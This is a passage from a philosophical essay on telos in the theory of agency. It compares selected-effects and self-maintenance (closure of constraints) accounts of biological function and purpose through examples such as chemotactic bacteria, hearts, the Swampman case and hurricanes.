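# Telos in a theory of agency: built-in purposes, the goals and values of agents, and which agent designs persist

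## What is a telos, and how does it differ from a function, a goal and a value?

A telos, from the Greek word for an end or goal, is a purpose that belongs to a thing itself, so that the thing can succeed or fail at fulfilling it. Teleology is the practice of explaining things by their purposes. Someone who asks why a heart contracts may want to know what causes the contraction (an electrical signal, and muscle fibres that shorten in response) or what it is for (circulating the blood). In johnswentworth, Kumar and Petersen's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), Ramana Kumar calls these questions "how come?" and "what for?", labels he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chemist who studies rust needs to ask only "how come?", but biologists need both questions, or at least talk as if they do. For example, they say that a heart that stops pumping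 has failed, which nobody says of a river that runs dry.

It is difficult to find what in nature makes such a statement true. The same difficulty arises in the theory of agency, the study of what it takes for a system to pursue ends, because agents are what people most readily describe as having purposes of their own.

Plato and Aristotle explained ends in nature differently, and later writers often conflate their accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026). In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the universe and every living thing in it on the model of eternal Forms, and the good towards which living things tend lies outside them. An acorn would grow into an oak because a maker fashioned it after a pattern, much as a carpenter builds a table to a plan. Aristotle put the end inside the organism. On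 his account, the acorn would have its own principle of change, which leads to the grown oak without a planner. The philosophers Moss and Nicholson credit Aristotle with founding the systematic study of organisms on this idea of an end within them.

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection removed the best argument for an external designer by explaining how organisms come to fit their surroundings without one. Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether the theory also eliminated purposes within organisms or gave them a legitimate basis, and philosophers still disagree.

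### The terms, applied to a bacterium

A bacterium such as *E. coli* drifts towards sugar when the water on one side of it contains more sugar than the water on the other. The cell swims in short straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules, and the chemistry behind them responds to the difference between the present concentration and that of a few seconds ago. The cell tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it.

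A **function** is what a part or trait is for. The function of the flagella, which are rotating filaments, is to propel the cell, and that of the receptors is to detect sugar.

A **goal** is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at and adjusts to reach. When a cell swims towards sugar, the goal of the swimming is to reach more sugar, and the cell drifts the other way if an experimenter reverses the gradient. Many things with functions have no goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers don't do anything that could arrive at an endpoint, as swimming and migration do. The goal of a behaviour is generally also a goal of the whole animal. For example, reaching a warmer climate is both the goal of a swallow's migration and the swallow's goal in flying south. Functions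 do not always transfer in this way. The function of a heart is to pump blood, but it would be odd to call that the function of the person.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two usually coincide, but they can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial light can show, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks that Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators. Even so, the goal and the function still differ, because the plankton respond to light but benefit from something that goes along with it. The bacterium's goal and function could differ in a similar way. If an experimenter supplied a molecule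 that fits the sugar receptors but that the cell cannot digest, the cell would climb the gradient and end up with nothing to live on.

Biologists also use "goal" in a stricter sense, which requires a mental representation of the goal. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, counted a bacterium's movement towards oxygen as goal-directed, but reserved the word "purposive" for behaviour that comes from such a representation. Researchers on animal cognition often use "goal" only in this stricter sense. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test with rats that press a lever for a reward. If a rat keeps pressing after the experimenter has made the reward unattractive, the pressing is a habit and has no goal in the stricter sense. From here on, "goal" has its broader meaning, which requires no mental representation.

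The bacterium's **telos**, if it has one, is an end that belongs to the whole cell and sets the standard by which the cell does well or badly. That end might be staying alive or leaving descendants. Evolutionary biologists often write as if survival and reproduction were an organism's overall goal and finding food an intermediate one, but this does not settle whether the cell really has such an end. The undigestible molecule shows why it is still useful to distinguish a telos from a goal. If staying alive is the cell's telos, the cell can reach the molecule its behaviour is directed at and still fail by its own standard.

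A **value** is what an agent cares about or ranks outcomes by, and may endorse on reflection. Someone could describe the cell's chemistry as ranking more sugar above less, but the cell cannot reflect on that ranking and endorse or reject it, as people can. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, tsvibt (2022) argues that human values come mostly after birth, using "values" broadly to include cravings, aesthetic preferences, life goals and morals. tsvibt hypothesises that people look back on their own behaviour, read into it a coherent agent with aims, and then adopt those aims as their own. If this is even partly right, some of a person's values began as interpretations of their own behaviour.

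An **agent** is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it in pursuit of goals. Writers disagree about how much more the word requires. At one extreme, Okasha reports, Dennis Bray credits even single cells with "knowledge" of their environment. At the other, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. A bacterium is an agent under the broad definition used here, but would not meet Davidson's standard.

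An **agent design** is a type of agent, defined by how its members represent the world, choose and act. Running and tumbling in response to a chemical difference is one design, shared by a vast number of cells. A design can persist when a cell that has it dies. For example, some *E. coli* cells burst and release a toxin that kills competing strains, and copies of their design may become more numerous as a result.

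### Two meanings of "constraint"

Writers on purpose and writers on selection mean different things by constraints on agents. An organisational constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged on the timescale of that process. For example, an enzyme steers a chemical reaction and is unchanged when the reaction ends. The bacterium's outer membrane is another example, since it holds together the molecules whose reactions power the swimming. Philosophers who ground purpose in self-maintenance look for systems whose constraints produce and maintain one another, a condition they call closure of constraints.

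A selection requirement is a property that a design must have to survive a given selection process. If sugar comes in small patches that soon disperse, a cell design with no way of reaching the next patch dies out. Selection theorems describe what kind of agent such a process favours across a broad class of environments. A selection requirement is not a part of the cell, and quite different structures could meet it. Conversely, a cell may contain an enzyme that directs its chemistry perfectly well but that its descendants could lose without harm.

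### Where a purpose comes from, and whether it needs an observer

A hammer is for driving nails because people make and use hammers for that. Its purpose is **derived**, meaning that it comes from another agent's purposes. A purpose is **original** if it does not come from another agent's purposes. Separately, a purpose is **intrinsic** if it does not depend on anyone's interpretation. An **interpretation-dependent** purpose exists only relative to someone who finds it apt to describe the thing as having that purpose.

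Both distinctions began in the philosophy of mind as distinctions about intentionality. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Philosophers have often treated the two distinctions as one. Dennett writes of "original (or intrinsic) intentionality", and Van Moer (2006) complains that many of his colleagues mix the concepts up. The philosopher Steve Petersen admits to the same confusion in a comment on Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay on meaning and purpose, and then separates the two. Original intentionality is the kind that no other intentionality brought about, and intrinsic intentionality is the kind that does not depend on interpretation. He adds that the distinction can also apply to teleology.

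Two more bacteria show that the distinctions are independent of each other. Suppose a biologist engineers a cell to digest spilled oil. That purpose is derived, because it comes from what she wanted. Someone who thinks the cell would still be supposed to digest oil if everyone forgot about the project holds that its purpose is also intrinsic. Now take a wild bacterium that nobody made. If it has a purpose, no other agent conferred it. Someone could still hold that it has a purpose only in the sense that observers predict it well by ascribing one. Those observers are not giving the cell a job, so on this view its purpose is original but depends on interpretation.

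People who miss this tend to argue about different claims without noticing. In the dialogue with Kumar, Petersen says that a hammer's function is relative to intentions, and that if its owner starts to use it only as a doorstop, there is no deep fact about whether it is still for nails. Kumar replies that the hammer has its function "for itself", and that it was a potential doorstop all along. Petersen had introduced the phrase "for itself" for functions that benefit the system performing them, as a heart's pumping benefits an animal. Kumar meant that something about the hammer's arrangement of matter makes it functional, whoever benefits. Petersen came to see this as a different and plausible thesis, that the hammer's function is intrinsic. Both can accept that the hammer's purpose came from its makers.

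Demski suspects that the contrast between original and derived is "chasing a ghost". If a theory traces every purpose back to whatever process optimised the thing, the hammer's purpose would seem to derive from people and people's purposes from evolution, leaving natural selection as the only source of original purpose. On the definition above, however, a purpose is derived only if it comes from another agent's purposes, and Darwin's theory, as Okasha says, rules out the idea that evolution itself is directed at a goal. Purposes that come from evolution can therefore still be original.

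### Why biologists distrust teleology

In 1988 Mayr listed four reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial in biology. The oldest is that it suggests a special life-force. In the early twentieth century, for example, the embryologist Hans Driesch argued that physics and chemistry could not account for the organisation of living things, and posited an "entelechy" to explain it. Another reason is that teleology seems to need backward causation. If reaching the sugar later explains why the bacterium swims now, an effect explains its own cause. A third is that teleology conflicts with mechanistic explanation, which has no place for a life-force or a future cause. The fourth is that it attributes mind where there is none. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff report a further complaint, that nobody can test teleological claims.

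Backward causation is probably the easiest of these to answer. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" so that biologists could discuss goal-directedness in organisms without implying a designer or a cause in the future. Mayr adopted the word and supplied a mechanism, an evolved and mainly genetic program that guides the process and encodes its endpoint. Because the program exists before the process starts, every cause comes before its effect, and the explanation holds even when the endpoint is never reached. Okasha objects that the genome is far too responsive to its surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. He thinks the explanation may need only an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to cause the behaviour. Such a state need not be conscious, but it is an open question whether every process that biologists call goal-directed involves one.

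The worry about mind is harder to answer. Psychologists have found that people see intention and purpose from an early age, often where there is none. Okasha suggests that a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's change into a frog may have little in common beyond the reaction they provoke in human observers. If so, goals in nature would depend on human interpretation, and a biologist who described them would partly be describing her own reactions.

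### Three tests for an account of purpose

Philosophers who want to keep purposes while avoiding these problems usually judge an account of function by three tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them canonical in the current debate, though not everyone accepts them.

An account of functions should make them explain something. If the bacterium's receptors are for detecting sugar, that should help explain why the cell has them or how it manages to feed. Some philosophers do not accept this requirement. They use goal-directedness to describe behaviour, and regard it as what science has to explain.

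An account should also distinguish functions from *lucky side effects*. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what noses are for. Bacteria that swim toward sugar leave visible rings in a laboratory dish, which microbiologists find useful, but making rings is not the function of their sugar receptors.

Finally, an account should allow for *malfunction*. A cell's receptors are defective if they no longer respond to sugar, but they must still count as being for detecting sugar. Petersen illustrates this idea with a remark he thinks he remembers from a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton. An old computer version of solitaire snapped any illegally placed card back to its previous position. A rule that players cannot break does not function as a norm, and similarly, a purpose that a thing could not fail to fulfil would not be a standard for it.

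The malfunction test has prominent opponents. Robert Cummins analyses a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so a heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. His account explains capacities well. But a heart with a hole in it that cannot pump enough blood doesn't make that contribution, and Cummins accepts that it therefore lacks the function. His analysis also allows parts to have functions in bringing about disease or death, which some philosophers count in its favour and others think is too far from what biologists mean. Giving up malfunction is a bigger problem for the idea of a telos than for Cummins's purposes, since a telos by definition sets a standard that its owner can fail to meet.

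The first question for a theory of agency is how an agent's telos relates to its goals and values. In a bacterium the telos and the goal rarely differ, but a person may agree that some end is natural to human beings and still not want to pursue it. The essay *The Purpose of Purpose* gives two accounts of how purpose relates to value, depending on what "value" means: in one sense, purpose underlies values, and in the other, the mechanism that assesses value creates purpose. The second question is whether having a telos explains which agent designs persist. Selection already offers an explanation of why so many bacteria run and tumble: cells that did so found more food and left more descendants. Anyone who adds that the cells have a telos needs to show what this explanation leaves out about their persistence.

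## Does a purpose come from a history of selection?

Philosophers of biology who want an account of function to allow for malfunction mostly look to the past. On their view, a heart is for pumping because of what earlier hearts did. Larry Wright gave this idea its modern form in 1973, when he proposed that "the function of X is Z" means two things:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

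A bacterium has sugar receptors because they detect sugar, and it can detect sugar as a result of having them. Holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because people would have noses even if nobody had invented spectacles. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with re-orienting the whole debate. He reads much of the later work, including some by philosophers who resist that description, as refining Wright's idea.

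Wright wanted his analysis to apply widely, so he didn't specify what kind of "because" he meant. Christopher Boorse argued in 1976 that this made the analysis too broad. In one of his cases, a gas hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before she can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes as a result of the leak. The leak therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, even though it isn't for anything.

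### Natural selection supplies the "because"

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander repaired the analysis by saying which causal history counts. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In her full definition, a part's function is whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. The leak has no function on Neander's definition, because no earlier leaks helped anything reproduce.

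The heart's pumping meets the definition in four steps:

1. The hearts of an animal's ancestors pumped blood.
2. Pumping carried oxygen and nutrients around the body, so ancestors with good pumps left more offspring than rivals with poor ones.
3. The offspring inherited the genes for good pumps. Those genes spread, and selection kept removing harmful mutations from them.
4. The animal has a heart today partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped. Pumping is therefore the heart's function.

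Hearts also make a thumping sound, which has as long a history as the pumping. But the sound fails the second step, because animals whose hearts pumped equally well in silence would have left just as many offspring, and none could have survived with a heart that thumped without pumping. Doctors now use the sound for diagnosis, but that use is too recent to explain why animals have hearts.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a broader definition, under which an item can acquire a function in two ways. First, it can be a copy of earlier items that did something, and exist because they did it. Hearts and instincts get their functions this way, and Millikan argues that words and customs do too. Second, it can be the product of a device whose own function is to achieve some result by making items like it. Millikan calls functions of this kind "derived proper functions". Her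 use of "derived" is broader than the one introduced earlier, because the device need not be an agent with purposes.

Wright, Boorse and others objected that selection can't be part of what "function" means, because William Harvey announced the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the statement that water is H2O, and isn't an analysis of what people mean. Neander is more willing to analyse concepts, but thinks the concepts to analyse are those of the relevant scientists, in this case biologists. Both replies seem adequate. Harvey could find out what hearts are for without knowing what makes it so, just as people could recognise water without knowing its composition.

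### How the account does on the three tests

The selected-effects account does well on two of the tests almost by definition. Naming a trait's function gives a short causal history of the trait, so functions explain why traits are there. The account also separates functions from lucky side effects, as the contrast between the heart's pumping and its thumping shows.

The selection account's clearest advantage over its rivals is that it allows for malfunction. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Millikan makes the same point about a can opener that won't open cans and a mating display that attracts no mate. Cummins's analysis does not allow for malfunction, and it arguably also gives clouds the function of producing rain, since they do so within the water cycle. Millikan accepts that clouds function *as*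 rain producers but denies that they have a purpose, and she thinks Cummins has given a good account of something other than purpose.

Paul Davies argues that the account cannot allow for malfunction. If a heart is by definition something with the function of pumping, and only things that can pump have that function, then an organ that cannot pump isn't a heart, and so isn't a malfunctioning one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers by sorting traits into types partly by their structure. That seems right, because a pathologist can identify a failed heart by its chambers and valves without first checking whether it pumps.

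According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who build on these functions take them to be descriptive. On this view, saying that a diseased heart fails to perform its function doesn't by itself imply that anyone ought to do anything. Similarly, the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 presumably has the function of getting the virus into cells, but it doesn't follow that people should help it do so.

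### Functions that shift, and functions that are new

Traits often persist after the reason they first spread has gone. Feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and only later because they helped to control flight. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, feathers will always have all of these functions. Flying would also still be a function of penguins' flippers, because selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for flight.

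Godfrey-Smith's 1994 "modern history" theory counts only recent selection. Selection continues even after every member of a species has a trait, because it removes harmful mutations as they arise. In flying birds, it still removes mutations that make the feathers worse for flight, but it no longer does so in penguins, so their feathers have lost that function. Peter Schwartz noticed that if no harmful mutations arise for a while, selection has nothing to remove, and under this theory the trait would lose its function for no good reason. He suggests that a trait keeps its function during such a period as long as it remains useful.

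Critics such as Ron Amundson and George Lauder complain that accounts based on history are too vague about when a trait gains or loses a function, and that nobody can test the claims. The vagueness doesn't seem very damaging, since forelimbs stopped being wings gradually and there may be no exact date to find. Testing is a more serious problem because, as Amundson and Lauder point out, palaeontologists generally can't recover the selection pressures on extinct animals. They may have to work out what a fossil limb could do, as Cummins's analysis recommends, and leave open what it was for.

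Other traits are too new to have an evolutionary history. An immune system makes antibodies against infections that the animal's ancestors never encountered, and a brain acquires concepts of things that didn't exist when brains evolved. Millikan's concept of derived functions can account for these traits. If the immune system has the function of making antibodies that fit whatever invades, a new antibody derives its function of binding the new invader from that system.

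Justin Garson instead widens the idea of selection, arguing that *differential retention*, in which some items last longer than others because of what they do, can create functions even when nothing makes copies of itself. Suppose a brain keeps one connection between neurons and loses another because the first helped to steer a movement. The surviving connection then has the function of helping to steer that movement. This idea is useful because it lets learning create functions within a single lifetime, but it needs some limit. A hard pebble outlasts the soft ones on a beach because it resists wear, and it would be strange to conclude that the pebble has a function.

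Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that the whole debate relies on an oversimplified picture of evolution. The value of a trait often depends on how common it is. For example, if predators learn to hunt moths of the most common colour and overlook the rest, a new colour spreads while it is rare but loses its advantage as it becomes common. The same colour helps moths at one time and harms them at another, so "the effect for which selection favoured it" may not identify anything that explains the present population. Traits can also change the environment that selects them. Christie and colleagues allow that the account may fit some simple cases, but think complicated cases are so widespread that the simple ones are of little interest.

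Okasha replies that the problem may be less severe if such processes usually settle into a stable equilibrium. In the moth example, whenever the new colour became rarer than its equilibrium share, predators would overlook it more often and it would recover. Its effect on predators would then explain why the colour stays in the population. Garson instead thinks that Christie and colleagues have mistaken what functions are supposed to explain. The long debate about final causes is about what a trait is there for, and the answer must often cite a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even when the full story is more complicated. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the account less ambitious, because a partial contribution can explain why moths have the colour at all without explaining why a third of them have it.

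### Building meaning on function

Some philosophers use selected-effect functions to explain how thoughts can be about things. The main attraction of this approach, called teleosemantics, is that it allows for mistaken thoughts.

A crude causal theory holds that a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat in front of her. Cats usually cause this state, but this time a fox did, so the theory implies that the state represents "a cat or a small fox". Joan's belief would then be true, and so would every other apparent mistake, because the theory broadens what a state represents to include whatever caused it.

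According to teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of responding to, rather than whatever causes it. Fred Dretske, for example, suggested that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. If learning kept Joan's state in place because it indicated cats, then the state is supposed to occur when there is a cat, and it is in error when a fox sets it off. A false belief is like a diseased heart in that neither does what it is for.

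A history of selection doesn't always determine exactly what a state represents. A frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect, including a dangled scrap of meat, and will starve among insects that keep still. Its ancestors ate because their nerves responded to small moving things, and because enough of those things were food. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's state represents food or only something small and moving. A frog that leaps at an inedible pellet is mistaken on the first view, but on the second it has seen the pellet correctly and is just unlucky.

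### The duplicate in the swamp

Donald Davidson described the best-known counterexample in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules there form an exact duplicate of Davidson. This duplicate, called Swampman, walks around and asks the way to a coffee shop. His heart pumps exactly as Davidson's does, but it was not reproduced from any earlier heart, and he has no ancestors who benefited from having one. On the selected-effects account, his heart therefore has no function, and if teleosemantics is also right, he isn't thinking about coffee when he asks for directions.

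Millikan accepts the result for functions, "rather brazenly". She compares the duplicate to fool's gold, which has misled many people who know what "gold" means. In the actual world, she says, nothing nearly so complex and well fitted to survive has ever lacked the right kind of history. A thing's present structure is therefore an excellent sign that it has a purpose, just as litmus paper turning red is an excellent sign of acid, though turning litmus paper red isn't what makes something an acid. Millikan adds that her case doesn't depend on duplicates being improbable, because if one existed, the sign would just have failed that time.

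She accepts the result because she requires functions to explain why traits are there. Davidson has a heart because earlier hearts pumped, but Swampman has one by coincidence, so its pumping doesn't explain why it is there. Anyone who insists that Swampman's heart is for pumping must therefore drop that requirement or find something else for functions to explain.

Ramana Kumar is willing to drop the requirement for a history of selection. In the dialogue by johnswentworth and colleagues, he calls evolution a "red herring" because it explains how something as unlikely as a working heart came to exist, whereas he wants to know what about the heart gives it a function. Swamp hearts still pump, and he thinks denying them a function misses the point of caring about functions. John Wentworth adds that evolution also produces junk DNA with no function, so having a function must take more than having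 evolved. Neander and Millikan can accept that example, since they require selection for an effect and not just an evolutionary past. But Kumar's objection does count against them if "function" is meant to explain how the thing works now.

But the complaint is less persuasive when the heart is faulty. Suppose lightning had duplicated a man whose heart could not pump. Kumar can't say that this swamp heart has its function because it pumps. He would need some other fact about its present structure that makes it *supposed* to pump. Petersen, who also dislikes the Swampman result, notes in a comment on Demski's essay that such facts have been hard to find. A history of selection easily explains why Davidson's heart is supposed to pump, but Swampman's heart has no such history.

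Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, uses a new version of the Swampman case against teleosemantics. He grants Millikan's later argument that Swampman is not a genuine example of a system with representations. On that argument, scientific kinds group things that are alike for a good reason, such as shared ancestry, but Swampman is like people only because philosophers stipulated it. Richmond asks whether cognitive scientists' explanations depend on history. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams would build equally good models of how their man remembers and finds his way about, and both would describe him as representing things. If removing the history makes no difference to those explanations, then representation, as cognitive scientists use the idea, does not depend on history. Researchers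 reason in the same way when they conclude that a task does not depend on part of an animal's brain because the animal can still perform it after losing that part.

This is a strong argument about representation, provided that nothing else makes up for the missing history. Richmond notes that something else might do so in the brain studies too. The argument applies less easily to hearts, because Richmond limits it to explanations of how a system does what it does, and accepts that selection history matters to how an organism came to be organised as it is. Neander and Millikan use functions to explain how organisms came to be organised as they are.

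In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski frames the question as a choice between two notions of optimisation. A thing is *historically optimised* if some process in its past optimised it, and *structurally optimised* if treating it as optimised predicts its features well, whatever its past. Swampman is only structurally optimised. Demski sees a problem with each notion. The problem with the structural one is that somewhere in the universe, atoms of gas must at some moment drift into the shape "1+1=2". If structure is enough to give Swampman's thoughts meaning, it seems the gas must mean something too. A commenter tries to avoid this conclusion by pointing out that Swampman has working mechanisms that produce and use his thoughts, while the gas has no such mechanisms.

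Demski also offers several replies for those who prefer a historical account. One is to accept that Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything, because a theory of meaning only has to fit the world as it is. David Papineau defends teleosemantics this way, arguing that an imaginary liquid that behaved just like water would be no argument against water's being H2O. Demski also suggests, more playfully, that whoever invented the thought experiment did the optimising. The most useful reply is that Swampman's brain would start to correct his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so they would soon have a history of their own. Demski notes that this reply doesn't work for theories that trace all meaning to evolution, but it does work for Garson's, because his kind of selection can happen within a lifetime.

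### Agents that carry no record of their purpose

If the selected-effects account is right, an agent's telos is a fact about its origins. It is intrinsic in the sense defined earlier, because what happened to the agent's ancestors doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But it isn't located in the agent's present structure, and the agent need not represent it. Frogs leap at small moving things because ancestors that did so left more descendants, but no part of a frog has to represent descendants. A biologist with a complete wiring diagram of a frog could predict every leap without knowing what the leaping is for. She could make a good guess, since present structure is usually reliable evidence of past selection, but she would have to infer the frog's history to do so.

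The account primarily assigns functions to parts and traits, so getting from there to a telos for the whole agent requires a further step. Neander defines a function as a contribution that a trait made to the inclusive fitness of ancestors. The obvious candidate for the whole organism's end is therefore passing on its genes, with staying alive as a means, though a whole doesn't always share the functions of its parts.

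Millikan's broader definition also gives functions to learned behaviour and conscious intentions. She argues that an intention's function matches its content, so if a woman intends to buy bread, the function of her intention is to get bread bought. Her heart and appetites get their functions from her ancestors' reproduction, and her habits get theirs from what she has learned. On this account, these purposes need not agree with one another.

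## Does a purpose come from a system's maintaining itself?

Philosophers who look for a heart's purpose in the living body rather than in its ancestry usually start from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts are means and ends to one another. The heart supplies the lungs with blood, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. He called such a thing a "natural purpose". Mossio, Montévil and Longo (2016), in *Theoretical principles for biology*, credit Kant with setting the direction for the scientific study of biological organisation. On his view, they explain, the parts of an organism cannot exist by themselves. The components of a computer, by contrast, survive when someone takes the machine apart.

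*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) connects Kant's idea with a contrast between organisms and artefacts. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while an organism appears to be directed at its own growth, survival and reproduction through its own activity. Like most writers in this tradition, Nahas calls the organism's purpose "intrinsic", but this report calls it "original" and the knife's purpose "derived". Kant didn't think the purposes people see in nature were really there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people can't help understanding living things as purposive because their cognitive faculties are limited. A natural purpose would then be original but still depend on interpretation. Kant's modern successors want to remove that dependence, so they need to explain in physical terms how parts can produce one another.

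### Closure of constraints

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things "autopoietic", or self-making. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that this idea doesn't specify which components make one another, or how an organisation can be closed while the body constantly takes in matter and energy. Without those details, any causal cycle might seem to qualify as autopoietic, including the water cycle.

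Their solution is to separate processes, in which things change or get used up, from the constraints that channel those processes. A structure C is a constraint on a process in which A becomes B, at a timescale τ, if it meets two conditions:

- At timescale τ, the process has a different result, or reaches it in a different way, with C acting on it than without.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same through the process at timescale τ.

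An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and it returns to its original shape when the reaction ends. The timescale matters because the enzyme does change over shorter periods, as it binds to other molecules during the reaction, and over longer ones, as it decays. Blood vessels also meet both conditions. They channel oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell and keep their shape while the blood passes through, although they grow new branches over longer periods.

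A constraint doesn't supply the process with matter or energy. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which pushes the blood along, because the energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which each beat partly uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns that chemical energy into movement of the blood and is much the same after the beat as before it.

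Because constraints wear out, something has to repair or replace them. One constraint *depends* on another if the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to act as a constraint. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the instructions. The ribosomes and RNA are also constraints, because building the enzyme doesn't consume them. The enzyme acts on its reaction at one timescale and is produced at another.

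A set of constraints realises **closure** when its members depend on one another and contribute to maintaining one another. A sloping plank constrains the movement of a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does nothing to produce or repair the plank, so there is no closure. The water cycle doesn't have closure either, because a cloud turns into rain and so is an input to the process, not a constraint on it. If functions require closure, then clouds don't have the function of producing rain, which Cummins's analysis arguably gives them.

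### Where the loop closes in a small cell

A much simplified cell shows how this works. It takes in sugar and amino acids, and has four kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What it channels | How the cell renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Transporters | Sugar and amino acids entering the cell | Ribosomes build new ones from amino acids |
| Enzyme | Sugar turning into fatty molecules | Ribosomes build new copies from amino acids |
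| Membrane | The movement of the contents, which would otherwise drift apart | The enzyme makes new fatty molecules for it |
| Ribosomes and RNA | Amino acids joining into proteins | Older ribosomes build their protein parts, and other enzymes copy the RNA |

The membrane completes the loop, because it depends on the transporters and the enzyme, and they depend on it. The membrane needs new fatty molecules, which the cell makes by letting sugar in through the transporters and converting it with the enzyme. The transporters and the enzyme need replacing too, and ribosomes can replace them only while the membrane keeps the amino acids close together. The sugar isn't part of the loop, because the cell consumes it and has to keep getting more from outside. The cell's constraints therefore form a closed loop, although the cell is open to matter and energy.

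Under this definition, the enzyme depends on the transporters because they let in the amino acids from which ribosomes build it. They also let in the sugar that the enzyme works on, but that alone wouldn't make the enzyme depend on them. The enzyme and the transporters would just be two constraints acting one after the other on the same chain of reactions.

Timescales explain why damage to the loop may not show at once. If an antibiotic blocks the ribosomes, the existing enzymes keep working. The cell fails only as they wear out and nothing replaces them.

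### Functions without selection

The organisational account of function builds on this loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, its supporters generally agree that a part has a function when what it does helps to maintain a complex organisation, which in turn keeps the part in existence. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines functions as causal relations subject to closure in living systems. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping sustains the body, whose circulation brings oxygen to the heart's cells. The account doesn't require a history of selection, so Swampman's heart, which has no function on the selected-effects account, would have one as soon as its pumping helped to keep the heart alive.

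It is also easier to get from the functions of parts to a telos for the whole on the self-maintenance account than on the selection account, which needs a further step. On the self-maintenance account, parts have functions only because they help to maintain a whole, so continued self-maintenance is the obvious candidate for the whole's end.

The account does reasonably well on explanation, one of the three tests. It explains why a heart is still there, though not how animals came to have hearts. It also excludes most lucky side effects, such as the heart's thumping. But if a doctor hears a murmur and repairs a valve, the sound has helped to keep the heart in existence. A defender could reply that the doctor isn't one of the constraints that the patient's body produces, but the case shows that the account depends heavily on where the organisation ends.

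Malfunction is harder to explain in terms of self-maintenance, because a heart that can't pump isn't helping to maintain anything. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, answer that a function is what the rest of the organisation "dynamically presupposes". The liver, lungs and veins all rely on the heart pumping at a suitable rate for their own maintenance, so a weak heart malfunctions when it pumps less than they need. This answer works well while the body still needs the failing part, but less well once the body has adjusted. Someone with one dead kidney may live for decades on the other, and it is then hard to say what in her present organisation makes the dead one *supposed* to filter blood. On the selected-effects account, it is supposed to filter blood because her ancestors' kidneys did.

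### Flames, hurricanes and cells

Some nonliving systems also help to keep themselves going. A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour keeps the flame hot enough to vaporise more. The hot gases rise and draw in fresh air. But the flame doesn't make the wick or the solid candle that channel its fuel, and it gradually destroys both.

A hurricane is a harder case. Warm, moist air rises from the sea, and its water vapour releases heat as it condenses, which drives more air upwards. The low pressure underneath draws in wind, which picks up moisture from the sea. The circulating wind arguably constrains the air passing through it, and that air sustains the circulation. So a hurricane seems to maintain at least one of its own constraints.

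Mossio, Montévil and Longo say that organisation requires a division of labour, in which different parts have different roles and depend on one another. A hurricane has little of this, because it has one large pattern, whereas a cell has many structures that do different jobs and rebuild one another. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is very unlikely outside biology, but acknowledge controversy over whether systems like hurricanes have some simpler kind of self-determination. Anyone who thinks a hurricane has no purpose therefore has to treat the division of labour as essential and explain why purpose begins there.

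### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon looks for the simplest system that would have an end of its own. He notes that self-organising processes such as hurricanes tend to use up the very conditions that sustain them. His hypothetical *autogen* joins two such processes so that each keeps the other from running to exhaustion. It works in five steps:

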